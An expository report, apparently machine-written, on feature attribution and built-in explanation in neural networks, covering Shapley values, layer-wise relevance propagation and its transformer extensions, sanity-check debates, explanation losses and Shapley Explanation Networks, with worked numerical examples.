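# Layer-wise explanations and explanation regularisation: building interpretability into a neural network during training

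## Background: feature attribution and Shapley values

A neural network reaches a prediction through so many intermediate calculations that the people who built it often cannot tell which parts of the input mattered. Most explanation tools use a separate procedure, applied after training, to score each part of the input. A smaller line of research makes the explanation part of the model's design, either by building networks that yield scores at every layer or by adding a penalty on unwanted explanations to the training objective. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) combined the two approaches in ShapNets, networks whose layers compute Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory.

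### Layers, losses and regularisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a middle layer outputs is a hidden representation of the input, and each position in that list is a hidden unit. Hidden units acquire their roles during training, without anyone specifying what they should represent.

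The training loss measures how badly the network does on examples whose answers are known. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Each training step computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

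Low loss on the training examples is rarely the only thing developers want, so they often add a regularisation term, a penalty that favours some kinds of solution over others:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

A familiar penalty is the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages large weights. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the task loss. In explanation regularisation, the penalty is an explanation loss, a quantity computed from the model's own explanations. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the aim as optimising a model jointly to predict correctly and to explain those predictions well. The explanation must therefore be differentiable with respect to the parameters and require little enough computation to be recomputed at every training step.

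### Feature attribution

The explanations in this report are mostly feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The features might be income and age in a loan model, words in a text classifier or pixels in an image classifier. For a classifier, the quantity explained is normally the score of a single class. An attribution that relates the final output directly to the inputs, leaving out the layers between, is an output-level explanation.

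There are dozens of methods, and four of them come up repeatedly in the work on explanation by design.

- **Input gradients.** The attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly. One backward pass through the network is enough. The weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that produced the output.
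- **Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this as the repair. The user picks a baseline input, such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled. The results add up to the change in output, at a cost of 20 to 300 calls to the network.
- **Grad-CAM.** This method is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score, add them up and keep the positive part. The product is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the standard networks they used.
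- **LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words or grey out random image patches, record the predictions, and fit a simple linear model in which samples close to the original count for more. Its coefficients are the attribution. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them around ten minutes.

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey attributes much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, above all how a feature's absence is defined. Computing Shapley values requires making that definition explicit.

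### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the value divides the model's output among them. The simplest way to treat a feature as absent is to replace its actual value with a reference value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this version Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and ShapNets use it.

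The procedure starts with every feature at its reference value. It then switches the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and credits each with the change in output at the moment of its switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

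φᵢ = Σ ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ equals 5 at the input (1, 3) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Its two features can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
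|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 2 | f(1,3) − f(1,0) = 3 |
| x₂ first | f(1,3) − f(0,3) = 5 | f(0,3) − f(0,0) = 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The attributions, 3.5 and 1.5, sum to 5. The term 2x₁ goes wholly to x₁, and the product x₁x₂, worth 3, splits evenly because neither feature can produce any of it alone. The input gradients are 5 and 1. Multiplying them by the feature values, a common variant, gives 5 and 3, which sum to 3 more than the output. Integrated Gradients agrees with the Shapley values in this case, but it does not always. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the same input and reference, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature a half. They consider a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

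The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of method. If the reference moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₁ no longer differs from its reference value, and the attributions become 0 and 3. The model and its prediction are unchanged, but the prediction is now compared with an output of 2. A good reference is hard to choose in practice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) argues that an all-zeros reference can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. A reference of average values is odd too, because a person of exactly average height gets an attribution of zero for height, however heavily the model uses it.

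Some versions avoid a fixed reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. This takes the data into account, but it can give credit to features that don't affect the model's output, because they correlate with features that do. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on a diabetes data set in which seven of the ten features ended up with no effect on the output. Those seven still received nonzero expectation-based values, although their Baseline Shapley values were zero. However, the baseline version evaluates the model on mixtures of the real input and the reference, some of which may be unlike anything in the training data.

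Shapley values are also hard to compute. The example needed four outputs, one for each subset of two features. Each additional feature doubles that number, so exact computation takes up to 2^d evaluations for d features. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of feasibility at roughly twenty features, which need about a million evaluations. Even a small 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and 2^784 has 237 digits. Sampling a few feature orders at random gives an unbiased estimate, but each order still requires about one evaluation per feature.

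Lundberg and Lee offered two faster approximations. KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights on the samples, so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if all subsets were included. In practice it samples a small fraction of the subsets. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for the small components of a neural network and combines them backwards through the layers with a chain rule like the one for derivatives. It treats the composition of the components as linear, so the result is approximate for most networks.

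### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

The main argument for tolerating these difficulties is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a constant plus one term for each feature present, a class that includes LIME. They proved that, once the treatment of absent features is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties together.

Local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its output at the reference input. In the example, 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 − 0.

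Missingness requires a feature at its reference value to receive zero attribution. At the input (1, 0), x₂ equals its reference value, the output is 2, and the attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be smaller in the second. For example, if g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 2x₁x₂ replaces f, switching on x₂ still adds nothing when x₁ is absent, but it adds 6 instead of 3 when x₁ is present. The attribution of x₂ therefore rises from 1.5 to 3.

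The theorem singles out one attribution for each definition of a feature's absence, but it does not determine which definition to use. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore think that citing uniqueness to defend "the" Shapley value is close to meaningless. The properties also do not automatically hold for approximations such as KernelSHAP with few samples.

### Post-hoc and built-in explanation

All the methods above are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. This is an advantage over CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which computed its heat map from the network's own weights but worked only after developers had replaced the network's final layers and retrained it. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, that change raised the classification error on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, from 30.4% to 33.4%, while Grad-CAM left the error unchanged. The disadvantage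 of post-hoc methods is that the explanation requires a second computation, which is often slow and often approximate, and comes only after training.

A built-in explanation is one that the model computes as part of making its prediction. The simplest model with this property is the generalised additive model (GAM), in which each feature passes through its own function and the output is the sum:

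f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The individual functions can be arbitrarily complicated curves, and an analyst can plot each one. Switching feature i from its reference value rᵢ to its actual value changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(rᵢ), whatever the values of the other features. Feature i therefore gets the same credit in every order of switching, so there is no need to average over orders. If each function is zero at the reference, the terms of the sum are the Shapley values, and a single evaluation of the model gives both the prediction and its exact explanation. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved a corresponding result for Shapley values that average the absent features over the data, which holds even when the features depend on one another.

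A GAM cannot express interactions between features. In the function 2x₁ + x₁x₂, raising x₂ from 0 to 3 adds nothing when x₁ is 0 and adds 3 when x₁ is 1. In a GAM the effect would have to be the same in both cases, so no choice of curves can reproduce the function. This is often tolerable for tables of data, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that GAMs with a few interaction terms can often compete with less transparent models. It is a bigger problem for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. If terms can include any number of features, every function counts as a GAM, but the terms become unreadable and there are many ways to divide the same function among them. Wang and colleagues designed ShapNets to keep the GAM's built-in explanation while allowing features to interact.

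### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, and plausible if it matches what people consider good reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers regularly confuse the two. Researchers still commonly use the distinction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate dimensions of quality and adds a third, whether the explanation helps its user.

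An explanation can reflect a classifier accurately and still look wrong to a reader, as an example in the LIME paper shows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words make no sense as reasons, but they did reflect the classifier. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted theological vocabulary instead would have looked much better to a reader but hidden the fault.

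Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, even when the explanation is built into the model. Their example is attention, the weights with which many language models combine information from different words. Some researchers took these weights for ready-made explanations until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Checking is especially important for explanation losses, because human judgements about good reasons measure plausibility, and a loss built on them rewards plausibility directly.

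### What layer-wise attribution and explanation losses add

A layer-wise attribution is available at each layer of the network, for its hidden units or for the input features. Even the two-feature example shows what this adds to an output-level explanation. The attributions 3.5 and 1.5 would be the same for the function 3.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which has no interaction. But if a network computes f by adding two hidden units, one for 2x₁ and one for x₁x₂, the attributions to those units are 2 and 3, which shows that more than half of the output depends on both features at once. A single map from output to input leaves out far more in a deep network, where later layers repeatedly combine the results of earlier ones.

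Using explanations as a training target addresses another shortcoming of post-hoc methods, which can reveal a bad rule but cannot remove it. Ross retells a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. With an explanation loss, developers can penalise reliance on asthma during training, which pushes the model towards another rule that fits the data. The choice of explanation depends heavily on computing time. Ross uses input gradients because running LIME on a whole data set at every training iteration could be prohibitively slow. A ShapNet computes the attributions in the same forward pass as the prediction, so Wang and colleagues can penalise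 them directly, for example to make them sparse or smooth.

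## Attribution at every layer of a trained network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a post-hoc method that scores the hidden units of a trained network as well as its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the score of one class and divides it among the units in the layer below. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. A single backward pass therefore gives relevance scores for every layer.

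### From the output back to the inputs

The basic rule reuses sums that the network has already computed. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through a connection with weight wᵢⱼ. It contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and unit j adds up all such contributions to get zⱼ. LRP gives unit i the same fraction of j's relevance as its fraction of that sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit that feeds several units above it receives a share from each, and its relevance is the total.

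Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A and B, and an output of 6. A contributes 4 to the output and B contributes 2, so these amounts are their relevances. A received 1.5 from x₁ and 0.5 from x₂, while B received 0.5 from each.

| Hidden unit | Relevance | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | (1.5 / 2) × 4 = 3 | (0.5 / 2) × 4 = 1 |
| B | 2 | (0.5 / 1) × 2 = 1 | (0.5 / 1) × 2 = 1 |
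| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The relevances sum to 6 at the output, in the hidden layer and at the inputs. This conservation property resembles local accuracy, but it applies to every layer. It holds only approximately in most real networks, because each unit also adds a constant, called a bias, to its sum. The bias absorbs some relevance unless the user redistributes that relevance. LRP needs no separate reference input, but it measures a contribution as activation times weight, which in effect treats an activation of zero as absence.

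Conservation does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the output, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it. They therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that, in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the input gradients by the feature values. In such networks, the rule therefore adds nothing new if only the input map is needed. It is also noisy in deep networks, because the gradients are, and it becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a hidden unit with a relevance of 4 receives 10 from x₁ and −9.9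 from x₂, the sum is only 0.1, and the shares are 400 and −396.

Several variants tame such cases. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which shrinks extreme shares but absorbs some of the relevance. The gamma rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before it computes the shares, so that positive contributions count for more. The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. It gives α times the relevance to the positive contributions and −β times the relevance to the negative ones, where α − β = 1. For the unit just described, the rules give very different answers. (The ε here is much larger than usual, to make its effect visible.)

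| Rule | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 400 | −396 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.9 | 40 | −39.6 | 0.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 7.9 | −3.9 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the rule in the last row, which assigns no relevance to negative contributions. Practitioners often mix rules within one network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for instance, uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for the pixels. An LRP map therefore depends on these settings as well as on the model, much as a Shapley value depends on the reference.

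### What a map of the inputs leaves out

Suppose a feature feeds two hidden units. One adds 5 to the output and the other subtracts 5, while other features supply the rest of the score. The basic rule gives the two units relevances of +5 and −5, so the feature receives 5 − 5 = 0. On a map of the inputs, this feature looks the same as one the network ignores, but the layer-wise attribution shows both paths.

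The zero is correct in the sense that removing the feature would leave this output unchanged. But if a change elsewhere in the input switched off the subtracting unit, the feature would contribute 5. A rule with α = 1 and β = 0 would give the subtracting unit no relevance, so even the layer-wise view would show only one of the two paths.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary attribution map as many such internal processes laid on top of one another. Its method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), separates them by channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces. CRP runs LRP from the chosen class down to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the image that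 channel's contribution came from, and its values sum to the channel's part of the class score. In a picture of a dog, the ordinary LRP map merged the contributions of a channel that responds to fur and one that responds to eyes. CRP produced a separate map for each and showed that the fur channel contributed more.

A map for one channel does not show what the channel detects, so the researchers collect the images in which the channel had the highest relevance for a given class. The older practice of collecting the images that activate it most strongly can mislead. In VGG-16, a standard image network, they found a group of channels that all responded to buttons and keys and seemed redundant based on activations alone. But the channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts had nearly the opposite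 pattern.

The researchers also used CRP to trace a fault. An LRP map for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark across the image, and the most relevant channels there detected the white strokes of written characters. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and concluded that the watermark helped the prediction but wasn't decisive. They then looked for other images where one of these channels had high relevance, and found similar watermarks in several other ImageNet classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. The same channel also helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could harm legitimate predictions.

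The best evidence that such explanations help people comes from a user study in the same paper. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They recruited non-experts online, assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods and asked them whether the border had influenced the model's predictions. People who saw CRP explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, they were close to chance, at 53.7% and 49.7%. Ordinary LRP and SHAP also did worse than CRP.

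CRP explanations include example images as well as maps for individual channels, so the study cannot separate the benefit of hidden-layer attribution from the benefit of examples. The participants also knew what fault to look for, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Their confidence and clarity ratings reflected their performance poorly. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, at about 77%, and the CRP group rated its explanations the least clear.

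### Extending the rules to transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine the tokens using attention weights. These weights depend on the input, which makes them awkward for LRP because its basic rule assumes fixed weights. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers and stopped it at a hidden layer to score attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some later versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them.

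Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the three operations that cause the most trouble:

- **Products.** When the network multiplies an attention weight by another activation, each factor receives half the relevance. This is the split that the Shapley value gave to x₁x₂ in the earlier example, and the researchers derive it from Shapley values with a reference of zero.
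- **Softmax.** This function turns raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. AttnLRP replaces it with a linear approximation plus a constant, and lets the constant absorb some relevance. The researchers justify this by noting that softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.
- **Normalisation.** These layers rescale activations to a standard size. A linear approximation at the actual input would lose almost all the relevance to its constant term, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

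For ordinary linear layers, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, which process images.

The researchers tested faithfulness by replacing parts of the input, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. If the attribution is faithful, the model's confidence should drop quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves.

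| Method | Llama 2 7B, predicting Wikipedia text | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 6.19 |
| Earlier transformer LRP, gamma rule | not tested | 6.06 |
| Earlier transformer LRP, epsilon rule | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| KernelSHAP | too expensive | 4.71 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | 0.01 |

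AttnLRP ranked first on both models, but for different reasons. On the vision transformer, almost all the improvement came from the gamma rule. Adding it to the earlier version raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. On the language model, where both versions used the epsilon rule, the new treatment of attention improved the score. Replacing tokens can produce unnatural inputs, so these scores depend somewhat on the replacement value.

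Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate attribution to hidden units in Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP picked out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the amplified neuron can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence that the cold neuron was necessary for "Arctic", because the researchers changed both neurons at once.

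Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested hidden-layer relevance more systematically in *RelP*, using activation patching as the benchmark. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. This measures the component's causal effect directly but takes a separate run for every component. A common shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. RelP replaces that gradient with a coefficient from LRP and, like attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

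The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model must name the recipient. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the gradient shortcut had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better in a range of other models with up to 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that LRP can explain hidden components faithfully, although it comes from one narrow task with three sentence templates.

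Other recent work has extended LRP, applied it or found gaps in it. *Revisiting LRP* shows that existing versions for transformers ignored positional encoding, the part of the model that represents token order, and therefore broke conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a mismatch between relevance and the effect of removing one input at a time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to write rules for each architecture by running LRP on the graph of operations that deep-learning software already builds to compute gradients. *CRANE* (2026) uses relevance to look for neurons that specialise in particular languages, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses token relevance to reduce false statements by models that handle images as well as text.

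### Insensitivity to later layers

The main objection to LRP and related methods is that many of their rules produce nearly the same map whatever the later layers compute. This objection arose from a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its combination with Grad-CAM as methods that failed the test.

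Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP and found a mathematical reason for the failures. Under a rule that passes on only positive shares, the relevance reaching each layer is a weighted average of the patterns passed down by the units above, and repeated averaging erases the differences between patterns. In the two-input example, unit A passes 75% of its relevance to x₁ and unit B passes 50%, so x₁ ends up with between 50% and 75% of a positive score, however the later layers divide it between A and B. Two such layers narrow the range to between 62.5% and 68.75%, and three narrow it to between about 65.6% and 67.2%. In a deep network, the later layers can therefore hardly affect the pattern, even though they determine the predicted class.

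Their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network, confirmed this. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The researchers also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance values. Under the affected rules, the two results pointed in almost the same direction by the early layers, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means exactly the same direction).

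| Method | Treatment of negative values | Sensitivity to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | Keeps them | Sensitive |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0; Deep Taylor Decomposition; Excitation Backprop | Drop them | Nearly insensitive |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Gives them less weight | Nearly insensitive |
| Basic rule in the final dense layers, alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers | Mixed | Only coarse changes on VGG-16; nearly insensitive on ResNet-50 |
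| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative gradients | Nearly insensitive |
| DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input | Lets positive and negative values affect each other | Sensitive |

The argument also does not apply to Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, because they use ordinary gradients or treat the model as a black box. The epsilon rule keeps negative contributions and, for small ε, stays close to the basic rule, so the argument does not obviously undermine AttnLRP's results on language models. The experiments did not include the gamma rule, which should become more vulnerable as γ increases because it approaches the positive-only rule.

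The affected rules were in common use. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that α = 1, β = 0 was more stable than α = 2, β = 1 on a deeper network, but a rule that ignores the later layers would also look stable. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, still cites the mixture of basic and alpha-beta rules as a suggested best practice. Sixt and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image datasets usually show one object per image. A map that highlights the main object looks right for the correct class, and few people check the map for another class.

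Several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They accept that explanations should respond to a model's parameters but object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. Random noise scores best on the usual measure of similarity between maps, so the test favours noisy methods. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass should stay irrelevant however the layers above change. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change either.

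They also compared the methods by covering the most relevant regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches and recording how far the class score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which reversed the ranking from randomisation.

These are good reasons to use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, as Binder and colleagues recommend, but they do not answer the objection to the positive-only rules. The cat and dog maps came from one intact network, with only the class changed, so neither noise nor surviving lower layers can explain why they were almost identical. Success in the covering test does not answer the objection either, because a map that ignores the class can still highlight the region that matters in a picture with one main object.

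In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the outcome depends on the task. They built images containing two objects and trained separate models to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in each case and passed their version of the test. However, models trained on different tasks differ in their early layers as well as their late ones, so this result does not show that the method responds to the late layers. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents two attempted repairs of the original test. One averages out noise, and the other avoids comparing maps for similarity.

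The original finding still stands for many rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) starts from it but interprets the maps differently, as displays of the input information that a network uses rather than scores for the inputs. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as the typical failure of methods with modified backward rules and give guided backpropagation as an example. A simple precaution for a layer-wise attribution is to compute it for two competing classes and check that the results differ.

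### Explaining a model without changing it

Bach and colleagues built LRP to run on trained classifiers, and computing relevance changes neither the weights nor the predictions. VGG-16 still used the watermarks after CRP had exposed them. Switching off channels does change the model, but it is a separate intervention and has side effects, as in the case of the puma's whiskers.

Relevance scores can guide further training. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends LRP from activations to individual parameters and uses the scores to steer fine-tuning. The fine-tuning changes the model, and LRP only supplies the scores. An explanation loss makes the link between attribution and training explicit, and developers can apply it at a chosen depth.

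Hidden units learn what to detect during training, so users of CRP also have to infer each unit's role from example images, sometimes for hundreds of channels in a layer. ShapNets avoid this step because their hidden layers keep one slot for each input feature.

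## Networks whose layers compute Shapley values

The hidden layers of a ShapNet hold Shapley values instead of ordinary activations. Each layer has one slot per input feature, containing that feature's Shapley values for the functions in the layer. The next layer takes these values as input, and the network's output is the sum of the slots in the last layer. Wang and colleagues built two versions. The Shallow ShapNet has a single such layer, and its explanations are exact Shapley values. The Deep ShapNet stacks several layers and can learn more complex functions, but its explanations can differ from the exact values.

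### The Shapley transform

The Shapley transform passes on the Shapley values of a function f, whereas an ordinary layer passes on the output of f. If f takes d features and returns one number, the transform returns d numbers, one per feature. These sum to the output of f at the input minus its output at the reference values.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂, with a reference of 0 for both features. At the input (1, 2), f equals 3, and the Shapley values are

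φ₁ = ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,2) − f(0,2)] = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

φ₂ = ½ [f(0,2) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,2) − f(1,0)] = 0 + 1 = 1

The transform therefore turns (1, 2) into (2, 1). At the input (3, 0), f also equals 3, but the transform gives (3, 0). The next layer can distinguish these two inputs, which it could not do if it received only the number 3.

A function can also return several numbers, in which case each slot holds a list of Shapley values, one per output. Wang and colleagues call the positions in this list channels. In the last layer of a ten-class classifier, each feature's slot contains ten attributions, one per class. The number of channels can change from layer to layer, but the number of slots always equals the number of features. In a colour image, each pixel has one slot, and its three colour values are the channels. The transform switches all three between their actual and reference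 values together, so the explanation has one attribution per pixel for each class.

### Modules that see only a few features

Exact Shapley values for a function of all d features take up to 2^d evaluations, so a layer cannot apply the transform to one large function. Wang and colleagues instead split the layer into many small functions. A Shapley module combines one such function, usually a small neural network, with the calculation of its Shapley values. Each function depends on only a few features, called its active set. The module gives all other features an attribution of zero, because switching them cannot change the function's output.

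A module on k features needs about 2^k evaluations of its function, one for each combination of actual and reference values. The two-feature example above used f(0,0), f(1,0), f(0,2) and f(1,2), and a module on four features would need 16 evaluations. Wang and colleagues usually keep k between 2 and 4. The function itself can still be as complicated as the developer likes. In their model for Yeast, a ten-class data set with 8 features, each module in the last layer contains a network with two hidden layers of 150 units.

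Post-hoc Baseline Shapley can evaluate a finished model on mixtures of input and reference unlike anything in its training data. Building the calculation into the model also reduces this problem, because each module evaluates its function on such mixtures for every prediction and training therefore adjusts its behaviour on them too. In a 2020 workshop version of the work, Wang and colleagues argue that this makes a ShapNet harder to manipulate than methods that rely on inputs from outside the training data.

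### The Shallow ShapNet

A Shallow ShapNet runs many modules in parallel and adds their results slot by slot. Suppose one module computes 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the function from the background section, and another computes x₂x₃. At the input (1, 3, 2), with all references at zero, the slots contain these values:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module on x₁ and x₂ | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
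| Module on x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Network | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 11 |

The bottom row contains the exact Shapley values of the whole function, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. This follows from what Wang and colleagues call the linearity lemma, which says that a weighted sum of the Shapley values of several functions gives the Shapley values of the same weighted sum of the functions. A Shapley value is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the weights in that average depend only on the number of features. If f = a·f₁ + b·f₂, then every difference for f equals a times the difference for f₁ plus b times the difference for f₂, so the same is true of their averages.

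The theorem that Shallow ShapNets compute exact Shapley values follows from the lemma. Let f be the sum of all the module functions. By the lemma, the slots contain the Shapley values of f. The network's output is the sum of the slots, which by local accuracy is f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference input. The network therefore computes f minus a constant. Shapley values depend only on differences between a function's outputs, so the constant cancels and the slots also contain the Shapley values of the network.

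As a side effect of this design, the output at the reference input is always zero. So a ShapNet classifier that applies softmax to its scores gives every class the same probability at that input, however it was trained.

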